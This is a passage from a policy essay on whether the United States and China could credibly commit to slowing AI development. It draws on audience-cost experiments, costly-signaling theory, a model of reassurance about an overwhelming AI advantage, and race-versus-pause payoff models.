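Other governments can also punish a broken promise, even if voters at home don't care. They may stop believing the country, which could then miss out on later agreements.

In May 2024 the political scientist Makito Takei gave 1,515 American adults a scenario in which either China or Japan announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment (a peaceful rise for China, military restraint for Japan). Because the buildup was otherwise the same, any difference between the two halves' answers came from the broken commitment, not fear of the weapons.

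In Takei's survey, learning that China had broken a commitment lowered Americans' belief in its future promises by 0.40 on a 4-point scale. The share who thought they would likely believe such promises fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drops were 0.16 and 5 points, and the 5-point drop was too small to rule out chance. Americans seem to hold a broken promise against a rival more than against an ally. If Chinese people judge the same way, a broken American promise would reduce trust more in China than in Britain or Japan, but Takei surveyed only Americans.

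Belief in future promises was also the only measure that showed a clear difference between China and Japan. Takei also asked whether people supported the policy change, would work with the government on shared concerns, and trusted the government and its citizens. Only three of these eight results, four for each country, showed a clear drop, and willingness to work with either government did not clearly fall. That helps anyone hoping to negotiate after a breach, but it also means that a country has less to lose by breaking a promise.

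An earlier experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) concerned a crisis over islands that both China and Japan claim. Americans who learned that China had violated commitments in another dispute had less faith in its promise not to exploit a concession. The drop was about 0.30 on a 5-point scale, or 7.5% of the scale's range, compared with 13% in Takei's experiment. However, in the scenario where China had broken its word, it had also behaved more aggressively, so some of the drop may reflect the aggression. Takei's experiment avoids this problem, and it also showed an effect without a crisis or any specific demand on the United States.

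A leader's excuses may work better at home than abroad. Kohama, Quek and Tago tested this in Japan in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (2024), using the real dispute between China and Japan. Explanations that reduced a leader's losses at home also led citizens to think their country's reputation had suffered less. But the explanations generally did not repair that reputation among people in the other country. An American president who left an AI agreement citing "new intelligence" might therefore satisfy American voters, while Beijing stopped believing American promises.

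### Whether a rival notices the cost at home

The risk that the public will punish a leader for breaking a promise reassures a rival only if the rival can see that risk. President Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba in 1962 is a standard example of a leader making it politically harder for himself to back down. Yet historians have found little sign that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, paid much attention to American domestic politics. Snyder and Borghard concluded more generally that authoritarian governments do not interpret democratic threats the way Fearon's theory requires.

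Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested whether citizens of a threatened country understand these costs. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that an unnamed country objected to a nearby US military base. In one version the country's leader did nothing, and in the other the leader threatened to remove the base by force but then took no action. Participants estimated how the country's people would judge their leader.

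American respondents expected a foreign leader's approval to be 29 points lower after an empty threat. They expected almost the same drop in a dictatorship (30 points) as in a democracy (27 points), and they found threats from the two about equally credible. Americans therefore seem to think that foreign leaders lose public support for making empty threats, even in dictatorships. They might also find a Chinese leader's public promise on AI somewhat credible.

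Takei and colleagues tested threats and did not ask whether people expect foreign leaders to face punishment for breaking promises of restraint. Americans punish their own leaders less for breaking such promises than for failing to carry out threats, or perhaps not at all, so a well-informed Chinese official should expect a weaker public reaction. The officials who advise China's leaders on AI may also reason differently from members of the American public answering an online survey.

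### Who can promise restraint

President Nixon had built his career on opposing communism before he visited Beijing in 1972. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" means that hawks, who favor a hard line, can make peace more easily than doves. When a dove proposes a deal with a rival, voters may suspect that the dove would have accepted almost anything. Hawks are not eager to make such deals, so when a hawk proposes one, voters can infer that it is good.

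Suppose voters initially think a possible AI deal with China has a 50% chance of being good. A dove would always propose a good deal, but would also propose a bad one 60% of the time. A hawk would propose a good deal half the time and a bad one only 5% of the time. If the dove proposes the deal, voters should raise their estimate that it is good to about 63%. If the hawk proposes it, they should raise it to about 91%. But the hawk passes up half of the good deals, so people who want a deal may still be better off electing the dove.

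Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), a series of survey experiments in the United States, that a hawkish president had an advantage in seeking better relations with a rival. People had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they were more likely to see a hawk who did so as a moderate. The advantage remained whether the effort succeeded or failed.

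Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found something similar for parties. Members of Congress gain from acting as people expect of their party, but presidents gain from acting against those expectations. A Democratic president may even have a political reason to fight a war that America will not win. If AI worked the same way, a Democratic president who had promised a slowdown would be under particular pressure to look tough when China seemed to be catching up, and could easily do so by dropping the slowdown.

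By the same reasoning, a President Vance would be well placed to persuade Americans that an AI agreement was not naive. He has spent years warning against heavy regulation, so he could win over Republican senators whose votes a treaty would need. A hawk can more easily convince voters that a deal is wise, but that does not show that he will keep it. Beijing might also be suspicious of a hawk's sudden interest in slowing down, particularly if Chinese officials already see American talk of a slowdown as a way to contain China.

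Donald Trump often changes course, but his supporters may still punish him for it. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition and found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down from a threat. The results also followed no partisan pattern when the leader was Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. The experiment took place before Trump had governed, so Americans may judge him differently now that they have seen him in office for years.

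Good relations between leaders do not guarantee public support for their agreements. Jungmin Han gives the example of Greece and Turkey, whose governments reached high-level agreements in the late 1980s even though only a third of Greeks supported cooperation with Turkey. If the public never wanted an agreement, it will do little to punish a leader who breaks it.

Chinese leaders also have to consider public opinion when they hold back. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston reported a 2015 survey experiment in China. People were more willing to accept concessions in a territorial dispute if the leader appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the costs of conflict to the country's development, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. They were less willing if the leader gave way to American military threats. A Chinese government could therefore probably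 defend limits on AI more easily as its own choice than as a response to American pressure.

Presenting an agreement as a victory can help too, but perhaps only one side can do it. In *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), Quek and John Koo found that Chinese people objected less to their government backing down in the trade war with the United States when the government described the result as a win. An American government statement calling it a win for America in the same terms could undo that benefit in China. An American president who called an AI agreement a triumph over China could therefore make it harder for China's leaders to keep.

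### Why AI makes punishment less likely

All of these experiments concern wars, weapons or trade, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. The most obvious difference is secrecy. Voters can hardly miss a president sending troops to war, but they may never learn that a government laboratory has trained a forbidden system. Let a be the support that a president would lose if voters discovered a breach and heard no excuse, q the chance that they discover it, and e the share of the loss that an excuse removes. The president's expected loss is

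q × (1 − e) × a.

In Levy and colleagues' experiment, a leader who broke the promise lost 12 points with the public, and the excuse reduced that loss by about 83%, to 2 points. If voters had an even chance of discovering the breach, a president with the excuse would expect to lose only 1 point. That would hardly deter a president who believed a secret project could decide the competition with China. The 12-point estimate may itself be too high, since Takei and Paolino found no penalty at all.

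Breaking a promise to stay out of a war puts soldiers in danger, which gives voters a reason to object besides the leader's inconsistency. Breaking a promise to slow AI might instead produce an American lead, new medicines or a stronger military, while any increase in the risk of losing control of AI would be hard to see, so some voters would regard the breach as a success.

However, most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so a president who sped it up would go against their policy views as well as break a promise. If Snyder and Borghard are right that publics care mainly about policy, those views would protect a slowdown better than any dislike of inconsistency. But they would protect it only while they lasted, and news that China had pulled ahead could change them just as the president was deciding whether to keep the promise.

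That news would also give a president an ideal excuse, because AI produces new facts constantly and the president would often be the only person with access to the relevant intelligence. In a follow-up to their main experiment, Levy and colleagues tested new intelligence and the agreement of military experts separately. Each reduced the penalty, intelligence slightly more, so a president might not need the experts' agreement.

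A carefully worded promise could weaken such excuses. People can take "We will slow AI" to mean only for now, and only if nothing changes. A president could instead promise not to exceed a stated amount of computing before a stated date unless inspectors confirmed that China had exceeded it first. Voters would then know which new facts could justify a breach, and a president who cited other intelligence would find the breach harder to defend.

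## How one government can reassure another about powerful AI

If the United States promised to stay under a stated computing limit, Beijing would know what it had agreed not to build, but not what a later president would do with AI far stronger than China's, if the United States ever got it. Chinese leaders who feared what that president might do could act first, by sabotaging American data centers or even going to war. To prevent that, the United States would need to give a believable assurance, meaning a promise not to harm or exploit another state.

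### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can back an assurance with a costly signal. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds. A government can tie its hands, for example by making a promise that voters would punish it for breaking, or it can sink costs by spending money immediately, for example on mobilizing troops.

These two kinds of signal differ in when the government pays the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the leader does later. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that these differences can combine in four ways, and names the two that were missing. A government pays an installment cost in the future whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. It pays a reducible cost at once but can offset it later by doing what it said it would. Bomb shelters, for instance, are expensive, but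 they reduce a government's losses in war if it carries out a threat to fight.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI. The table gives one example from the paper for each.

| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Publicly committing to test AI models |
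| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building facilities for testing AI |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Keeping account of how data centers use AI chips |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes | Investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret |

The last example fits its category loosely. A government may recover its investment in interpretable models because they are easier to fix, but it would recover just as much if it broke its promise. Some signals also belong in more than one row. CSET counts AI licensing rules as a sunk cost, but licensing costs money every year it continues, and a later government can repeal it.

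In 2017 Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0. For reducible costs, a cost of 2 raised the average rating from 3.1 to 4.0, and a cost of 10 raised it to almost 5.

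At a cost of 10, though, tied hands scored nearly the same, after starting from a much higher 4.5. The experiment therefore suggests that a small refundable payment can add credibility when a small penalty adds none, but it doesn't show that refundable payments are always more persuasive.

Officials may respond to such signals too. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, found that tied hands and sunk costs both influenced how members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve. But both experiments tested threats, and reassuring a rival is harder.

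### Why reassuring is harder than threatening

As a state grows stronger, its threats become easier to believe because it will be more willing to fight later, but its promises of good behavior become harder to believe. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that even a hostile state would behave well while others could still stop it. When China cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same. Chinese officials could now reason this way about American restraint.

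Governments also tend to give up more when they honestly signal peace than when they honestly signal a willingness to fight. A government that intends to fight loses nothing by committing itself to do so, and it can use the troops it mobilizes, but disarming leaves a peaceful government more vulnerable. If the United States gave up AI for cyberattacks to reassure China, for example, it would also be weaker against Russia. Peaceful governments may therefore send only modest signals, which hostile governments can copy without giving up much.

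Tied hands also weaken over time. Yoder quotes Fearon's warning that they work less well in long-term relations than in a crisis because "leaders and circumstances change over time". An assurance about AI might have to last through several presidencies.

A rival can misread a government's motives. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources, national identity or control of trade routes, and the United States would worry far more about control of trade routes. AI makes motives especially hard to read, because the same system can help design a medicine or a weapon.

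Proving that an AI project is harmless could expose military or commercial secrets, as Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Writing before the 2024 presidential election, he argued that governments and researchers should urgently look for ways to avoid this. Otherwise, he warned, militaries and companies would cut corners on safety because they could not tell whether their rivals were being careful.

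Brundage's standard requires outsiders to be highly confident that a project will not cause a catastrophe, whether by accident, misuse or theft, and that its developer's statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They should also be confident that the developer has no plans to harm anyone, and that outsiders would see any change of plan early enough to respond. Early warning is probably the hardest of these for a rival government to get, because a president can change a plan in one meeting.

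Brundage suggests tracking large amounts of computing power and paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims. He also wants high-profile experiments, inspired by one in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. But he concedes that a military able to prove itself harmless might choose not to, either to frighten an enemy or to keep its options open.

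### A model of an overwhelming advantage

Even a government that could prove its present intentions might be unable to promise credibly how it would behave once it became much more powerful. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models this problem. State A, which could be the United States, is about to gain an AI advantage so large that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. State B, which could be China, must decide beforehand whether to attack.

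A is either aggressive or restrained, and only A knows which. A restrained A would gain nothing by exploiting the advantage. A sends a signal, and B sees it and decides whether to attack. If B holds back, A gains the advantage and decides whether to use it to threaten B's survival. The model has four quantities:

- V_D is what an aggressive A gains by exploiting the advantage.
- m is the cost of A's signal.
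- c is what a war costs each side.
- V_B is what B loses if A exploits the advantage. It is larger than c, since otherwise B would never have a reason to attack.

If A ties its hands, it pays m only if it exploits the advantage. The payoffs are then:

| What happens | Aggressive A | Restrained A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −c | −c | −c |
| B holds back and A exploits the advantage | V_D − m | −m | −V_B |
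| B holds back and A refrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An aggressive A compares V_D − m with 0, so it refrains only if

m ≥ V_D.

Suppose V_D is 10, c is 3 and V_B is 30. If m is 12, exploiting the advantage would leave A worse off by 2, so A refrains. If m is 8, exploiting it would gain A 2. In that case, an aggressive A would give the assurance, wait until B could no longer resist, and then break it.

When m is 12, an aggressive A also gives the assurance, because B would attack without it. B therefore learns nothing about A's intentions, but it doesn't need to, because neither type of A would exploit the advantage. A large enough penalty solves the commitment problem without solving the information problem.

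If m is below 10, B has to rely on its own guess about whether A is aggressive. B loses 3 for certain if it attacks, and loses 30 if it holds back and A turns out to be aggressive. So B holds back only if it thinks the chance that A is aggressive is at most 3/30, or 10%.

The real penalties for breaking an assurance may well be too small to make it credible. American voters punish broken promises of restraint only mildly, if at all. Other governments can refuse to trade or cooperate with a country that breaks a treaty, but Delaney warns in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a country with superintelligence could outgrow the rest of the world and then have less to fear from being shut out. Patell and Guest think America would still lose something by breaking its word, because it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this alone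 would make an assurance credible.

Sunk costs can't reassure the other government, however large they are. Suppose A spends m on a gesture and can't get the money back. If A is restrained, it gains only the avoidance of a war, so it will spend up to 3. If A is aggressive, it avoids the war and can also exploit its advantage later, so it will spend up to V_D + c, or 13. An aggressive state would therefore pay for any gesture that a restrained one would. This reverses Spence's job market model, in which schooling is easier for the more productive workers. The spending also doesn't change A's later choice, because the money is gone whether or not A exploits the advantage.

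Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A owes them whatever it does. Reducible costs can work. If A hands over a deposit and gets it back only by refraining, an aggressive A will refrain as long as the deposit is at least V_D. In this model, it matters whether the cost depends on A's later conduct, not when A pays it. In practice, a deposit also doesn't rely on angry voters to impose the penalty.

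Patell and Guest find one case in which tying hands does reveal a state's intentions. An aggressive state A might fear that state B would catch up if A left its advantage unused. If A considered that worse than a war, and m were at least 13, it would rather fight immediately than give the assurance, so only a restrained A would give it. But war would still follow whenever A was aggressive.

### When the government changes

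So far, A's intentions have stayed the same, but elections and experience can change them. Patell and Guest therefore let a restrained A turn aggressive, with probability p, before it gains its advantage. If B holds back, its expected loss is p × V_B. If B attacks, it loses c. B therefore holds back only if

p ≤ c/V_B.

With c at 3 and V_B at 30, the limit is again 10%. If each American presidential election carried a 5% chance of a lasting change in the government's intentions, B would be willing to wait through two elections but not three, because the cumulative risk would be just under 10% after two and about 14% after three.

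However, the 10% limit matters only if the new government escapes the original penalty or gains more from dominance. For example, its supporters might not care about a predecessor's promise, or it might value dominance at 15. Otherwise, with m at 12, the new government would lose 12 and gain only 10 by seeking dominance, so it would refrain, and B could ignore the chance of a change. An assurance is therefore more reliable if the penalty is well above V_D and applies to whoever is in office.

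The limit also assumes that B starts out certain that A is restrained. B could not have learned this from A's signal, because both types would send it. If B starts out only 95% sure, the chance that A is still restrained when it gains the advantage is 0.95 × (1 − p), which is at least 90% only if p is about 5% or less. If B starts out 90% sure, it cannot tolerate any chance that A will change.

### What a government could do

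Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would be enough and suggest combining several. The simplest is regular diplomacy. In talks, American officials could give a rival evidence about American intentions, emphasize shared benefits such as AI research on disease, and learn whether their assurances were working. New officials could renew an assurance after an election. But private assurances are easy to give insincerely, and even an honest diplomat can speak only for the current government.

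The United States could also try to make its AI refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. In theory, developers could achieve this by including respect for other countries' sovereignty in their model specifications, the documents that describe how their AI should behave. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that would make exploitation impossible or nearly so.

Developers can't yet make AI reliably follow a specification, including a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also cheaply remove its refusals. China would have to believe that every secret American model had the rule, and that these models would not help build successors without it. Even a model that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people later turned into weapons. And a method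 that could permanently lock in respect for sovereignty could also lock in bad principles.

Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent or severely limit retaliation. It could also narrow the exceptions that let a president keep covert operations from most members of Congress. A 2014 bill on consultation, however, applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a brief attack by AI systems. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

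A more speculative proposal is for the United States to post a bond that it would forfeit if it attacked a rival. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips rather than money, because an aggressive government could behave well until it got its money back. The United States could keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely for as long as it liked. If it attacked, the host country could seize or destroy them.

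It is hard to know how large such a bond should be. A bond that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. In the model, if economic growth raised V_D from 10 to 30, a bond of 12 would no longer restrain an aggressive A. The United States could add chips over time, but each addition would give a government another chance to refuse. The United States might also recapture the chips by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

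Another option is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that would cut power to American military data centers if the United States struck first. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, United Nations sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. A power switch would be riskier, because an enemy could disable American defenses by faking evidence of an American attack.

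The United States could build weapons that work only for defense. Patell and Guest describe "active shields" that could fire only after an enemy attacked. A rival would need confidence in the whole arsenal, since a few defensive weapons would offer little reassurance if the United States also had many ordinary ones. Both sides would also have reasons to trick the sensors that detect an attack. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked.

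A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler than one that has to determine who started a war, because it only has to detect its own location. But it would be useless for retaliating against targets in that country, so a government that relied on such missiles would give up some of its power to deter an attack.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that the United States would not accept anything close to bonds, shields or automatic penalties today. They argue that restraint is more than a favor to an adversary, because its purpose is to spare the United States a war. They note that American governments sometimes designed nuclear forces during the Cold War to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

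### How much reassurance a rival needs

In the model's hardest case, B is certain that A will gain an overwhelming advantage. Patell and Guest argue that a real rival would probably doubt that such an advantage was possible, or that the United States was on course to gain it. A rival with these doubts needs less reassurance.

Their point is easy to add to the model. If B thinks the advantage will arrive with probability q, it holds back as long as

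q × p × V_B ≤ c.

If q is 30%, the limit on p rises from 10% to about 33%. A rival that expected to catch up within a few years would also need the assurance to last only until then.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will let one nuclear power safely disarm another. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that it will not, because the attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's related argument that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at finding its weapons.

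But B acts on what it believes. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that leaders might attack out of fear of a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. Their beliefs could also change quickly. If an American breakthrough raised B's estimate of q from 30% to 60%, the limit on p would fall from 33% to about 17%. An assurance that had satisfied B could then fail even if the United States had broken no promises.

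Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before very powerful AI arrives, because governments may misjudge what their rivals have or intend. Her argument and Patell and Guest's could both be right, since doubt about the advantage would make a rival more patient on average but also leave more room for a frightening mistake.

In the model, B can only go to war or wait. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists several less drastic options, including cyberattacks on data centers and hiring criminals to cut their cables. Suppose B would lose only 1 by sabotaging A, and the sabotage would certainly stop A. If B were sure that the advantage was coming, it would then hold back only if p was at most 1/30, or about 3%. If sabotage worked half the time, the limit would be about 7%. An assurance strong enough to prevent a war might therefore fail to prevent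 sabotage.

Nuclear weapons have the opposite effect. If retaliation raised the damage B would suffer in a war from 3 to 15, B would not start one even at a 50% risk of exploitation. If the damage exceeded 30, B would never start a war.

The model also assumes that A is a single decision-maker and that B has no chance of gaining the advantage itself. In the United States, companies build the most powerful AI, but Patell and Guest point out that a rival may not distinguish them from the government, since Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. The second assumption is a more serious simplification. If either country could win the race, each would need assurances from the other, and an American bond would not restrain China.

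Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would take action that set American AI back by at least six months. Together these imply a 42% chance that China would both expect the loss and take such action, although both figures are one researcher's judgments. He also finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it had an overwhelming advantage.

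Yet such an advantage might be less tempting to use than it is in the model. Delaney notes that confronting China could draw resources away from rapid economic growth and sacrifice the gains from trade. Confrontation could also put American cities at risk if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived. All of this would lower V_D. If V_D fell from 10 to 2, even the modest penalties that voters and trading partners can impose might be enough.

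## When slowing down is in a country's own interest

A small penalty is enough to make a government keep a promise if it would gain little by breaking it. The gain from racing ahead in AI depends on how much its leaders value winning and how dangerous they think the race is. If they fear losing control of a powerful system more than they fear coming second, they may want to slow down even without a penalty.

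### Three versions of one choice

Suppose the United States and China must each choose at the same time whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is America's payoff and the second is China's. T is a country's payoff when it races and the other slows down.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| US races | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If T is 5, America does better by racing whether China slows (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow is believable here only if breaking it carries a penalty of more than 2.

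If T is 2, cheating no longer pays, because a country gets 3 by slowing alongside its rival. But it still does better to race if it thinks the rival will race, so each slows only if it expects the other to. Let q be the chance, in America's estimate, that China will slow. America expects 3q from slowing and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it slows when q is at least ½. For any T below 3, q must be at least

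1/(4 − T).

That figure rises from 67% when T is 2.5 to 91% when T is 2.9, so each side's promise has to be more believable when cheating is more tempting.

If a race is dangerous enough, a country is better off slowing down even if it doesn't trust the other to do the same. Suppose T is still 2, but a joint race is worth −5 to each country because it would probably end in disaster, and slowing alone is worth −2 because one racer is less dangerous than two. Slowing is then better for America whatever China does, because America gets 3 instead of 2 if China slows, and −2 instead of −5 if China races.

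The two countries may not face the same payoffs. If T is 5 for America and 2 for China, and the other numbers are those in the table, China would slow down if America did. But America will race, so China will too.

### How much danger makes a pause worthwhile

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses develops superintelligence more slowly but with no risk of losing control of it. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely, so a "pause" in this model is closer to a slowdown than to a permanent ban.

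Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, both lose C.

Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the two states are equally capable. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and so expects 0.5. With the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time and expects

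0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 once C is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, though, pausing is worthwhile only when C is above about 8.9, because a state that pauses alone usually loses and still suffers from the rival's mistakes. The model therefore reproduces the three cases. When C is below 1.6, both states race. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to do the same. When C is higher, both pause regardless.

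For a state with chance P of winning when both make the same choice, the general conditions for pausing are

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e⁻ᴮ)(1 − P) − 1 if the rival pauses, and

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(eᴮ − 1)(1 − P) − 1 if the rival races.

Here r is the chance that a racing winner loses control, and B is the speed gained by racing (1.5 in the example). Roussel and colleagues keep r at 15% and vary C, but leaders also disagree about r. The next table varies only r.

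| Perceived chance that a racing winner loses control | Lowest C for pausing if the rival pauses | Lowest C for pausing even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

If a president rates the harm from losing control at 4 and the chance of it at 5%, the president races even if China has paused. At 15%, the president pauses if China does, and at 30%, the president pauses whatever China does. Evidence that raises the perceived risk could therefore achieve some of what a treaty would.

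However, it would have to persuade both governments, and each would have to know that the other was persuaded. If Chinese officials thought Americans privately put the risk at 5% while talking as if it were 30%, they would expect America to race. A candidate's sincerity about the danger therefore matters to Beijing as well as to voters.

A pause also becomes easier to justify if coming second is less disastrous. When W falls from 1 to 0.7, the first threshold drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence has nearly the same effect, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the outcome.

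A large lead changes which country is tempted to race. Suppose C is 2 and America would win 90% of the time if both countries raced or both paused. America pauses whatever China does, since it will probably win anyway. But China can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while America pauses, and it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. An American promise to slow would then be easy to believe, but a Chinese one would not.

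Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order and the international AI safety summit Britain hosted that year. This evidence is rather one-sided. President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the European Union has since postponed part of its AI Act. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Still, the paper draws the modest conclusion that competition dominates today, but the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume.

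The model leaves out some of the hardest problems. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may prefer a quick success to a safer future. It also assumes that both states consider losing control equally bad. The race in the model ends when one side wins, but in reality the losing state might continue and build a dangerous system of its own.

### Why the temptation may remain

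Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that shortly after the 2025 call for a ban, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment. This is a good argument against slowing down alone in the first two cases, but a weaker one against slowing down together, because the fact that China is racing now doesn't rule out a joint slowdown.

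More troublingly, the two countries may be close enough for a sprint to matter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. In the model, two equal rivals are more likely to both race than a clear leader and a distant follower are. If AI can speed up AI research, a brief sprint might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, which would raise T.

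Fear of a rival country can also cancel out fear of the technology. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium in September 2026 and warned about China (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). Amodei, who wants to slow down, also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Roussel and colleagues assume that a safe defeat is never worth less than 0. If American leaders instead thought a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they would care only about their chance of winning safely. Against an equal rival that paused, that chance would be 50% if they paused and 69% if they raced (82% × 85%). They would race however bad they thought losing control would be, unless the chance of losing control rose above about 39%.

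Nobody can measure these payoffs, so nobody can show which case the two countries are in. Self-interest may well be enough to start a slowdown, but relying on self-interest alone to sustain one is risky because leaders' beliefs can change quickly.

### What "we will slow if China does" achieves

A candidate who worries about being left behind can make a conditional pledge, which is a promise to act if and only if a named other party does the same. The value of such a pledge depends on the payoffs.

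When cheating yields a payoff of 5, America's pledge is not believable on its own, because America would gain by breaking it once China had slowed down. China therefore will not go first. By Schelling's reasoning, China could safely go first if America faced a large enough penalty for breaking its pledge, and China would then get 3 instead of 1.

The pledge is most useful when a country that cheats, by racing while the other slows, gets 2. If China visibly slows first, America's best response is to slow as well, and China knows this. If both must move at once, the pledge still doesn't prove what America intends, because even an America that planned to race would want China to slow, since it would then get 2 instead of 1.

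In the third case, the condition can only do harm. America wants to slow down whatever China does, and waiting for China would leave it with a payoff of −5 instead of −2. The implied threat to race if China races is also hard to believe, because carrying it out would lower America's payoff by 3.

A politician can pledge to slow AI development if China does without committing to anything. The pledge sounds cautious to voters who fear AI and tough to voters who fear China. If nobody has defined what counts as China slowing, a president can always point to a Chinese company that is still training new models. China's leaders can make the same pledge about the United States. Each government would then wait for the other to slow first, and both could keep racing indefinitely without breaking their pledges.

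Voters and foreign officials can test a conditional pledge only if it includes:

- **A named trigger**, such as a Chinese order keeping every developer below a stated amount of computing.
- **A deadline** for acting once the trigger occurs.
- **A way to tell whether the trigger has occurred**, including who decides and on what evidence.
- **Preparation begun in advance**, so that the government can act when the time comes.

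For example, a candidate might say, "If China orders such a limit and inspectors confirm it, I will impose the same limit within 30 days. My administration will publish the draft order and start training inspectors in its first 100 days." Inspectors might still miss a secret project, but voters could tell if the president had failed to prepare.

Preparation is also a costly signal, though a weak one, because a president could pay for inspectors and draft rules just to look serious.

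### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures on its website. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work.

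The letter's signatories wanted preparation for a slowdown. They did not promise to slow down themselves or ask the government to promise it, and the letter contains no trigger, deadline or way of deciding when to use the tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues for starting with preparation because if companies and governments wait until they need to slow down, it may be too late to build the means of doing so together.

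That is a good reason to support the letter, but a politician who endorses it commits to very little. In its own endorsement, OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI if progress became too fast "at some point in the future", without saying how fast that was or who would judge it. A president could say the same and fund years of research on inspection without ever slowing AI development.

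### Amodei's outline of a law

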